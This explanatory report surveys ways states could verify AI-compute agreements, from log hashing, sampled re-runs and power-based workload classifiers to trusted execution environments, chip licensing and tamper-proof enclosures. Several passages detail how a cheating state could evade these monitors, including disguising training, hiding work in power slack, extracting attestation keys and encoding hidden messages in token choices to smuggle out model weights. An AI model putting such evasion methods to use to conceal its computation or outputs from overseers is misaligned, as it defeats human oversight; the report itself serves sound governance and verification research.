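Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. It could choose among several, including timed signals and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare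 for them. The objection is sound, and the department could address it by requiring surprise audits.

The industry has not been consistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

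In July, legislators moved to add the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills gained support in November.

On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader whose approval was needed to attach all three bills to the defence package, whose text was expected within days, Faisal reported. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing in early December 2026 but not yet law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would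 pass at up to 65 percent.

The act would do only part of what an international agreement needs. It would help the American government find chips that leave the United States, but would not help the Chinese government check the much larger number that stay in the country. It also would not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Its main value for a future agreement may be the practical experience the Commerce Department would gain from tracking chips on a large scale while smugglers tried to defeat the tracking.

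## Can a state check what chips are doing without seeing secrets?

Suppose state A is confident that state B has 500,000 H100-equivalents, all in declared data centres. Together they could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days, so A also needs to know what B is using them for. B's records would show this, but they contain many secrets that B will not hand to a rival.

Several methods could let A check those records without reading them. Most need new equipment around the chips, but none needs a new kind of chip.

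### Fixing the record with hashes

Most schemes begin with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find a second file with the same hash. (If the file is short enough to guess, B has to add random characters first, or A could hash every possibility.)

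B can therefore send A a hash of each log entry and keep the log itself. A learns nothing about the contents, but B can no longer change them unnoticed, because if A later asks about an entry, B has to produce a file that matches the hash. This doesn't stop B from writing a false entry before hashing it.

### Re-running a random sample

Recomputation tests whether the entries are true. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips log their activity so that inspectors could check it later, partly by re-running some of the work. A version that works with existing chips would go like this:

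1. B logs each piece of work, including the model, inputs, outputs, software and settings. During training it also saves the weights at intervals, so that an inspector can re-run one stretch without starting from the beginning.
2. B sends A a hash of every entry.
3. The two states draw a random sample of entries. Each picks a secret number and sends the other its hash, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can steer the draw.
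4. B sends the full data for those entries to a sealed computing facility that both states trust.
5. The facility checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work, and reports only whether the results match.

If 1 percent of the entries are false, a random sample of 500 will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent. This probability doesn't depend on the length of the log. The entries must represent equal amounts of computing, or B could put all its false claims into a few enormous entries.

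If each entry covers one chip for one hour and A checks 500 entries a day, about 21 chips could re-run that sample within a day. The real facility would need to be bigger, because a large model needs many chips at once, but still tiny compared with B's data centres. Cheating slowly would not help B, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. On average, A would draw about 2,900 false entries before B finished, whether that took a month or ten years.

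False entries are also hard to make convincing. If a chip spent an hour training but is logged as answering questions, B has no genuine answers to record for that hour.

The sealed facility is the difficult part, because it raises the same fears of leaks and rigging as the information barriers for warheads do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

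### Why re-runs do not match exactly

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the answer. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. AI chips split long sums among many parallel units, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling at once.

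A tiny difference can change which word a model picks, and every later word then depends on the new one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though it always chose its top-scoring word.

Their method tolerates small differences and measures them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model scores every possible token, then the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If B logs the seed that generated the random numbers, an inspector can reproduce them.

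The inspector runs B's whole answer through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and works out which token should have won at each position. The difference is zero if B's token is the winner, and otherwise it is the gap between the winner's total and the total for B's token. The inspector averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

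In tests on three models, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. When the researchers secretly compressed a model to 4-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run, the method detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. With the largest model and mixed chip types, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a small change in the amount of randomness.

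Any tolerance gives B some room to cheat, because B could encode a hidden message in its choice among the acceptable tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips working at full speed, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Exact matching would remove that room, and it now looks feasible for inference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of the apparent randomness has identifiable causes. Re-runs matched to the last bit when they used the same chip type, software, number format, division of the model among chips, and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together). The exceptions came from one piece of software for compressed models.

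Most of these settings rarely change, so B would have to log only one extra number per step, the batch size. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts the exact results of several Nvidia chips, so the sealed facility might not need to own every type.

Both papers tested only inference. An agreement that permits training below a limit would require inspectors to re-run training too, and these results don't show how closely two training runs can match.

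### Work that B leaves out of the log

Sampling the log can't reveal work that B never logged. B could report a busy chip as idle, exaggerate how long its declared work took, or add unlogged requests to a batch. The proposed remedy is "compute accounting", in which A subtracts the chip-hours that the declared work needs from the total available. If 10 percent of B's computing remains unexplained, B could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months, compared with about 19 months if 1 percent remains unexplained.

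**Network taps** give A hashes of the traffic itself, so B can't choose what to report. The device in the fingerprinting paper would hash all the data passing in or out of a data centre. A passive splitter in the optical cable would give B a copy of the signal that goes to A, so B could confirm that it contains only hashes. The device would also overwrite spare fields in each packet and send packets on a fixed schedule, because B could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

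Taps at the edge of a data centre make it hard to get the results of secret work out, but they don't prevent the work. B could train a forbidden model and use it in the same building. The design also assumes that guards or inspectors can rule out other connections, such as a hidden radio. Taps on the cables between chips would reveal more, since chips exchange data constantly during large training runs. But Baker and colleagues list suitable taps and a way to analyse that traffic as unsolved problems, and they think the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

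**Memory checks** could reveal a hidden job because the job has to be stored somewhere. A secure processor attached to the chip could save a snapshot of the chip's memory at an unpredictable moment, and an inspector could compare it with what the declared work should have left there. If B knew when the snapshot was coming, it could move the hidden job out first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

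Rounding errors may also reveal extra work, because adding requests to a batch often changes the other requests' results. If B logs 16 requests but runs 20, an exact re-run with 16 may not match. However, Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results. For inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the stage in which the model reads the input. A careful cheat could look for combinations of batch size and input length that leave the results unchanged.

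**Power accounting** uses the fact that every operation consumes energy. A meter on the supply cable easily exposes a chip that B calls idle while it runs at full power. It is much harder to find hidden work on a chip that is also doing declared work, because A doesn't know how much energy each operation took. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much B could hide:

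hidden operations ≤ [(*r*max − *r*min) × *D* + *U*] / *h*

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, and *r*max and *r*min are the most and least energy each might take. *U* is the uncertainty about overheads such as idle power, and *h* is the least energy a hidden operation could take. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia A100 chips, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the numbers involved. B could run its declared work at the low end of this range and claim that it used energy at the high end. The difference of 1.09 picojoules per operation would be enough for two hidden 8-bit operations, which use 0.51 picojoules each. The table gives the resulting limit on hidden work as a share of the most work the chip could do at the declared precision.

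| What A knows or assumes | Most hidden work A can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as a realistic AI workload | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was never cold and empty during the period | 5.9% |

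The top figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. These limits are worst cases that B might not be able to reach, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. They also say that A currently has no trustworthy way to measure the clock speed, and that re-running the work barely helps without one. The figures in the last two rows depend on assumptions about B's behaviour that A can't confirm with the meter.

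Even 5.9 percent may be too much, because if that figure also held for H100s, B's 500,000 chips could perform 10^26 hidden operations in about 39 days. Power accounting is therefore useful only alongside other evidence.

### Telling training from inference

Workload classification uses a chip's power use or traffic to infer whether it is training or answering questions, without re-running anything. To train on some text, a chip first runs the model forwards, as it does when answering questions. It then runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, and updates the weights. The update mostly moves data through memory, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

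Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work. They recorded the readings once a second on nine types of chip, and their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate.

Over five rounds, they disguised training workloads and then retrained the classifier on the disguises. It learned to catch every disguise it had seen. But when the evader could study the previous version of the classifier, the retrained one caught only 43 to 87 percent of cases that used a disguise it hadn't been trained on. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of those cases, which is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips. All these figures assume that B can't falsify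 the readings, although B controls the software that reports them.

An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and their classifier was 97 percent accurate on models that were not in its training data.

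Three of their four disguises failed at least 99 percent of the time, even when the classifier had not been trained on them. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with brief updates to a small set of extra weights, and the classifier detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. The researchers then added a rule to check for the power dip during an update, which raised detection to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so B would need more chips or more time to finish.

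A classifier built elsewhere may fail on B's chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings. One labelled all processing of user inputs as training, and the other missed a training run hidden alongside inference.

Kimpson's alternative is to record what B's permitted work looks like on B's own hardware and flag anything different. On a single chip running a small model, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

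The original recording is the weak point. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A would have to watch the recording closely and later test the monitor with known training.

False alarms would also be a problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, most of it idle time. At that rate, 500,000 chips would produce more than 50,000 false alarms an hour, so A would have to wait for patterns across many chips.

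A power meter on a whole building would be simpler to install. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) adapted a method from sonar to track this rhythm as it drifts.

Varying the amount of work in each step hid training from up to 73 percent of five-minute checks. But over a full day, the method caught 87 percent of these runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model this way took 93 percent more computing. The power traces were simulated, though. B could also install batteries that smooth the rhythm in power use, so A might need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

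| Experiment | Signal | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own readings, nine types | 98.2% accuracy over all work, disguised or not | 43–87% caught when new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip, compared with permitted work | At least 99.9% caught | At least 99.9% caught, with a clean recording |
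| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% caught in five minutes | 87% caught within a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers tested different disguises. Kimpson did not test the one that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to see through.

A could also restrict B's traffic instead of interpreting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could still carry answers to users, which are small, but they would hinder training across groups, because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data.

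Suppose a group of chips produces 256,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, it needs about one megabyte a second of bandwidth to send them. At that speed, it would take more than two days to send one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, and a training run needs thousands of such exchanges. A group of 128 H100s working on its own would take over 60 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

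Limiting how fast chips can exchange data is attractive because inspectors need to see only the cables, not the code. However, newer training methods exchange less data, so the limit might have to be low enough to interfere with ordinary use.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed facility. B would run a model and produce a proof that a model with a particular hash turned a particular input into a particular output. A could check the proof without seeing the model, the input or the output.

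Such proofs are extremely slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. A chip ordinarily generates a token in about 30 milliseconds, so the proof took nearly 90,000 times as long. The ratio is even higher per user, because one chip can serve many users at once. An earlier system would have needed 23 days of preparation and then about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Newer systems are probably faster, but even with a thousandfold improvement, a proof would take about 90 times as long as generating the token.

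B would only have to prove a sample of its work. If A picked 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the 2025 system could prove them in about 42 machine-years, or roughly a month on 500 machines. But frontier models have far more than 7 billion weights, and proofs of training would be more demanding because they also have to cover the backward pass and every update.

A proof also can't detect unlogged work, because it shows only that the declared computation was correct. Kimpson and colleagues add that an operator can use a "hollow" model to pass some proofs of inference with little computation. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are more practical for small, very sensitive claims than for a data centre's whole log.

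### The layered designs of 2025

By 2025 researchers were combining these methods into complete designs. Baker and colleagues proposed six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

- security features built into chips
- network taps
- physical sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

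As in the search for hidden chips, the layers reinforce one another only if they fail for different reasons. Taps and sensors would probably both send their evidence to a trusted computing cluster for analysis. If B compromised that cluster, it could defeat both layers.

Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed a similar design in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also in July 2025. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that states could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that even secret military uses might need checking. They concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

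In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that classifying work by its power use would be difficult against a determined state, but perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Kimpson's experiments in 2026 supported the idea of recording permitted work first, though only on one chip. Cankaya's experiments that year made exact re-runs of inference more plausible, but neither set of results provides the trusted facility.

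### What A could check today

The table applies these methods to the facts about B's declared chips that A needs to establish.

| What A needs to know | Best method | How well it works in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The declared inference really happened | Re-running a random sample | Well in the laboratory, but it needs a facility both states trust |
| The chips did nothing else | Taps, memory checks and power accounting | Poorly; a meter exposes busy chips that B calls idle, but not work hidden beside declared work |
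| No training exceeded the limit | Re-running, current sensors and slow links between groups | Sensors detect honest training well, but some new disguises get through |
| Small training runs are not slices of a big one | Comparing hashes of each run's starting and final weights | Plausible if inspectors can re-run training |
| The inference is not for forbidden AI research | Testing sampled inputs inside the sealed facility | Unproven; it also needs an agreed definition of forbidden research |
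| The equipment is honest and leaks nothing | Splitters, joint inspection and sealed enclosures | Mostly designs |

To disguise one large run as several small ones, B would have to start each run from the weights the previous one produced. The matching hashes would link the runs. If B altered the weights between runs to break the match, the next run would start from weights with no logged origin, and A could ask where they came from.

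An agreement signed today would therefore depend heavily on people. Inspectors could live at the data centres and watch the cables being installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this kind of access can often replace missing technology, although it exposes more of B's secrets.

The most urgent problem for engineers is work hidden on chips that are also doing declared work, because a competent cheater would hide work this way rather than falsify a log entry.

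## What could be built into the chips themselves?

A power meter gives only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing, so it misses work hidden alongside declared work. A component inside the chip, or attached directly to it, could read the chip's data and instructions, and some designs could block forbidden work as well as report it. Engineers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. Location verification is one of the simplest. More advanced ones would sign a record of what the chip ran, shut the chip down when a licence expires, keep it out of large clusters, or enforce whatever rules the parties agree on.

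The difficulty with all of them is that state B owns the chips it has promised not to misuse. Its engineers can take the chips to a laboratory and practise tampering with as many as they like.

### Signed statements of what a chip ran

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program privately, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read or change it. Cloud companies use these environments to protect customers' data. They could also help to verify an AI agreement, because the chip can sign a statement of what it loaded. This process, called attestation, works roughly as follows:

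1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the basic software that controls it.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the program that B loads and signs the hash with its secret key.
4. State A checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program both states have approved.

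If the approved program trains a model and stops at 10^26 FLOP, A can confirm that B ran that program without having to see the model or the data. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a research system that attests to properties of large AI models on Intel processors and Nvidia's H100, but it does not address physical attacks.

Attestation has limits even when the hardware is sound. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one commercial version, explains that attestation proves which code the chip loaded, not that the code is correct. A also has to trust the manufacturer to leave out backdoors and keep its master keys safe, which would be hard for China if the manufacturer were American. And B can run other programs without asking the chip for a statement. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that software in a trusted environment can provide evidence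 of how B used its chips but can't prevent B from using them in other ways. A would still need compute accounting to find the unreported work.

Scale has become less of an obstacle. The H100's trusted environment covered one AI chip at a time, while frontier training uses thousands. In January 2026 Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack whose trusted environment covers 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors and the links between them, VentureBeat reported. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production.

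### How researchers broke trusted environments

Physical security has got worse, or at least researchers now know how bad it is. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts to build a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier team had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang's team extracted secret signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them forge statements about what those machines were running. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running unprotected work, by presenting a statement from a different computer. The newest version of AMD's system leaked keys too.

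Part of the cause was that Intel had given up a stronger form of memory encryption so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel says it can't repair current processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand attackers with physical access, according to SecurityWeek. That position is reasonable for cloud customers, whose provider guards the building, but in an agreement between states, the guards would work for the state whose compliance is being checked.

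Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract a root key from the first generation of AMD processors with this type of protection.

A should therefore treat a statement signed by B's chip as supporting evidence, not proof. The evidence would be stronger if resident inspectors kept B from opening the servers. A could also register every chip's key and reject statements that credit one chip with more work than it could do. B would then need more than one stolen key to hide a large training run.

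### Chips that stop without a licence

Under offline licensing, a chip works normally only while it holds a valid licence, a short signed message that sets how long or how much the chip may compute. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance. Staff can deliver the next licence by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. Each licence must include a new random number generated by the chip, so that B can't reuse an old licence or copy it to other chips.

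*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2024 RAND proposal in which a chip without a valid licence slows to 1 percent of its normal speed. At that speed, B's 500,000 H100s could still reach 10^26 FLOP, but it would take about 19 months instead of six days.

The scheme's effectiveness depends on how long licences last. With a three-month licence, an example Petrie and Aarne use, B could renew all its licences, break the agreement the next day and complete about 15 such training runs before its chips slowed down. Licences would have to expire within six days to stop B from completing even one. Frequent renewals are a burden on operators, and a licence that arrived late could halt lawful work. Limiting licences by number of operations instead of days creates another loophole, because B could secretly leave chips idle and save up their allowance.

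A licence also contains no information about what the chip is doing, so the issuer needs other evidence, such as attestation or inspections, to decide whether B should get the next one.

No AI chip on the market has a licensing feature for enforcing an agreement, although Intel has sold processors with functions that customers pay to unlock. A manufacturer could add one to some existing chips through a firmware update. But physical interference during start-up can sometimes make a chip accept firmware that its manufacturer never signed.

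James Petrie has designed a tougher version for future chips. It spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each checking the licence itself and controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. B would have to defeat blocks all over the chip instead of one switch. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 transistors to include proper defences against electrical snooping and interference. Nobody has made such a chip, so the dispute is still theoretical.

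### Limits on the links between chips

Designers could let a chip exchange data quickly only with a small authorised group of other chips, instead of counting the chip's work. RAND researchers called this idea "Fixed Set". It serves the same purpose as the slow cables that inspectors could require between groups of chips in a data centre, but B couldn't undo the limit by changing the cables.

Ansari cites a proposal, prompted by a US government request for comment, to cap communication between a group of chips and anything outside it at 1 gigabyte a second. The fastest links on an H100 carry 900 gigabytes a second. Under the cap, a group would need more than three minutes to send a full set of updates for a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each. That is far too slow for ordinary training, in which chips exchange results about once a second.

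The cap would slow training much less if the chips exchanged updates rarely. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1, a model built with decentralised methods, synchronised once every 38 minutes, so a three-minute transfer would take up less than a tenth of their time. Ansari found no quantitative study of what cap would stop frontier training but allow legitimate work.

### FlexHEG: a programmable inspector beside each chip

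Fixed limits also become outdated as AI changes. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a device whose rules the parties could rewrite. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip's work. IFP also supports this approach, arguing that without secure hardware, software methods are either too expensive or too easy to undermine.

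In the most secure version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip must pass through an "interlock" that the guarantee processor controls. The processor can read this traffic, encrypt it so that only approved chips can use it, and block it if the work would break a rule. It can also check the AI chip's arithmetic by repeating a small sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to double-check one of that chip's 192 main computing units. If B stays within the rules, the processor can sign a certificate that reveals no more than "this model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train".

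When many chips work together, a running total can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends the new result back. The correct total is 3,000, but if each message included only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. To avoid this, each guarantee processor would keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to a result and send the whole list with the data. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

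B could also try to disguise the weights from one training run as ordinary input to the next. To prevent this, the processors could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had vouched for it or B had registered its hash months earlier. With a three-month wait, B would need at least 30 months to chain ten runs of 10^26 FLOP into one of 10^27.

More complicated rules are much harder to automate. For example, to confirm that a company had run a safety test properly, the processors would need an accurate record of what thousands of chips had computed and a reliable way to interpret it. Petrie and Aarne consider this feasible but think it requires significant research. The interlock could also slow the chips down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take computing equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity, but Ansari notes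 that nobody has published the total overhead of routing a chip's traffic through such a device.

New rules would arrive as signed software updates. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties, for example four out of five, had signed it. Major changes could require more signatures than minor ones. To keep B from ignoring a new rule, the chips could require regularly renewed licences that name the oldest acceptable version of the rules.

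Chip owners would reasonably fear that the rules could become stricter without limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent right to return to a minimal set of rules, such as a cap on cluster size. But nobody could then fix a flaw in those minimal rules without the owners' cooperation. Signatures also leave open which governments should hold the keys.

By 2024, a team had begun work on a prototype using off-the-shelf parts that cost under $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. The team did not intend the prototype to meet the full security requirements.

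### When the owner is the attacker

The enclosure is the hardest part to get right, because a guarantee processor is useless if B can cut it out or read its keys. How strong the enclosure has to be depends on whether B wants to cheat in secret or is willing to leave the agreement openly.

A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows inspectors whether someone has opened it, may be enough to deter secret cheating even if it can't keep B out. B would need about 10,000 of its 500,000 H100s, or 2 percent, to reach 10^26 FLOP in 290 days. If B tampered with that many, inspectors who examined 115 chips chosen at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, provided that they recognised the damage. They might miss it, since researchers have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in the Cold War. Inspectors could combine several kinds of seal with cameras.

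Evidence of tampering is no use against a state that tampers openly. For that case, engineers would need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before the attacker can remove the controls. A fine wire mesh in the walls could detect cutting or drilling, and a battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. If the device detected an intrusion, it would erase its keys and destroy essential circuits, for example with a voltage surge.

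Banks and other users of cryptography already buy small devices of this type. Petrie and Aarne count four with the highest American security rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and know of no public report of anyone breaking into one. But AI chips produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening that releases it might also allow an attacker to insert tools.

AI chips also break often. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions and traced most of the unexpected ones to faulty hardware. Technicians can't repair a chip if opening its enclosure destroys the chip, so operators might have to install spares inside each enclosure and leave the broken chips in place. A false tamper alarm would also permanently disable a working chip.

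Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate how much work each chip would take, which matters most. A hundred laboratories that each needed a week per chip would take almost two years to free 10,000 chips, whereas ten laboratories with a one-hour method would take six weeks, working around the clock.

Ansari argues that a state can't afford to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, so governments should aim for hardware that makes tampering detectable rather than impossible. This is persuasive for attacks that alter each chip, but less so for software flaws and stolen keys, because a single flaw or key may work on all of the state's chips. Designers should therefore worry more about the attacks on trusted environments than the small scale of those attacks suggests.

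### Built in, or fitted beside the chip?

A guarantee processor built into the AI chip itself would be best placed to observe the chip's work. It would also be much harder to remove, because B would have to alter signals inside the chip. But only the chip's designer can build one in, existing chips would not have one, and new chips would take years to replace them.

Engineers could add a separate device to existing chips sooner. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it in the network card, which carries data between a server and the rest of the cluster. Data-centre operators can already swap this card for another maker's, so the device might work with Nvidia, Google or Huawei chips. Their easier alternative is a plug-in module that manages the server, but it sits away from the main flow of data, so B could more easily feed it false readings.

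Any added device can be disconnected, and smugglers could divert chips before anyone installs it. Enclosing the AI chip and its guarantee processor together would help. Pairing them cryptographically, so that the chip will not run without that specific processor, would also help, but that again requires the chip designer's help.

An agreement covering existing chip stocks in both countries would probably have to start with added devices. Koopmanschap and Barten hope that such devices could also cover chips without built-in security, but consider it an open question whether the devices would work in every case.

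### Why both sides must inspect the design and the factory

A guarantee processor raises the same fears of leaks and rigging as the information barriers for warheads. State B would also have to worry that a processor designed by State A contained a hidden command to shut down B's data centres in a crisis. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by sabotaging chips during design or manufacture than by attacking them in a laboratory, because one change can affect every chip in a production run.

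Petrie and colleagues therefore insist that the hardware design and the rule-checking software be open source, so that each side's experts can examine them. Nvidia would not have to publish the design of its AI chips, because the guarantee processor can be a separate and much simpler part that doesn't rely on the AI chip working as claimed. Engineers could adapt OpenTitan, an existing open-source security chip design.

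The parties would then have to confirm that the factory made what the designers published. Inspectors from both sides could watch production, pick finished processors at random and compare detailed scans of them with the design. As with site visits, a few hundred random scans would probably include a doctored processor even if only one in a hundred were doctored. If every processor were doctored, any sample would include one, but the inspectors would still have to recognise the change.

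Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to make sabotage harder. The parties could use chips with a repeating structure and program them after manufacture. Irregularities would be easier to see, and a saboteur at the factory could not be sure what each part of the chip would later do. Or they could install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree.

Signing keys need similar care, because a fake device with an accepted key could issue false certificates. Each party that monitors the factory could publish its own list of the devices made there, and others could check that the lists match.

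IBM and Private Machines reveal little about how their enclosures detect tampering, probably because secrecy makes an attack harder. But rival states could hardly rely on an enclosure that only one of them understood, so they would need a design that still works after attackers have studied it. Even then, Petrie and Aarne admit, it may be very difficult to rule out that a state involved in the design introduced a subtle weakness.

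### How mature the mechanisms are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI computing on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or working prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the ratings most relevant to chips.

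| Mechanism | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with today's commercial trusted environments | Near-term | Protection from an owner who opens the machine |
| Attestation that resists a state | Requires R&D | Secure hardware that covers a whole cluster |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | A tamper-resistant prototype |
| FlexHEG certificates | Requires R&D | A strong enclosure and automated rule checks |
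| Off-switches and licences in hardware | Requires R&D | A manufactured chip that has survived attacks |
| Limits on links outside the chip | Near-term | New training methods that need less data exchange |
| Limits on links inside the chip | Speculative | A cap that blocks training but permits ordinary work |
| Training that starts only when several governments sign | Speculative | Any prototype, and a rule for missing signatures |

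Sending inspectors is the only currently deployable method that Ansari classes as verification. The mechanisms that would be most useful for a treaty are mostly in the two lowest categories.

These ratings come from one researcher's reading of public literature, not from a survey of chip engineers, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Ansari also says the central weakness of Nvidia's trusted environments is that they are restricted to a single AI chip, but this is no longer true of the Vera Rubin rack. The low rating for attestation that can resist a state still seems right because of the physical attacks.

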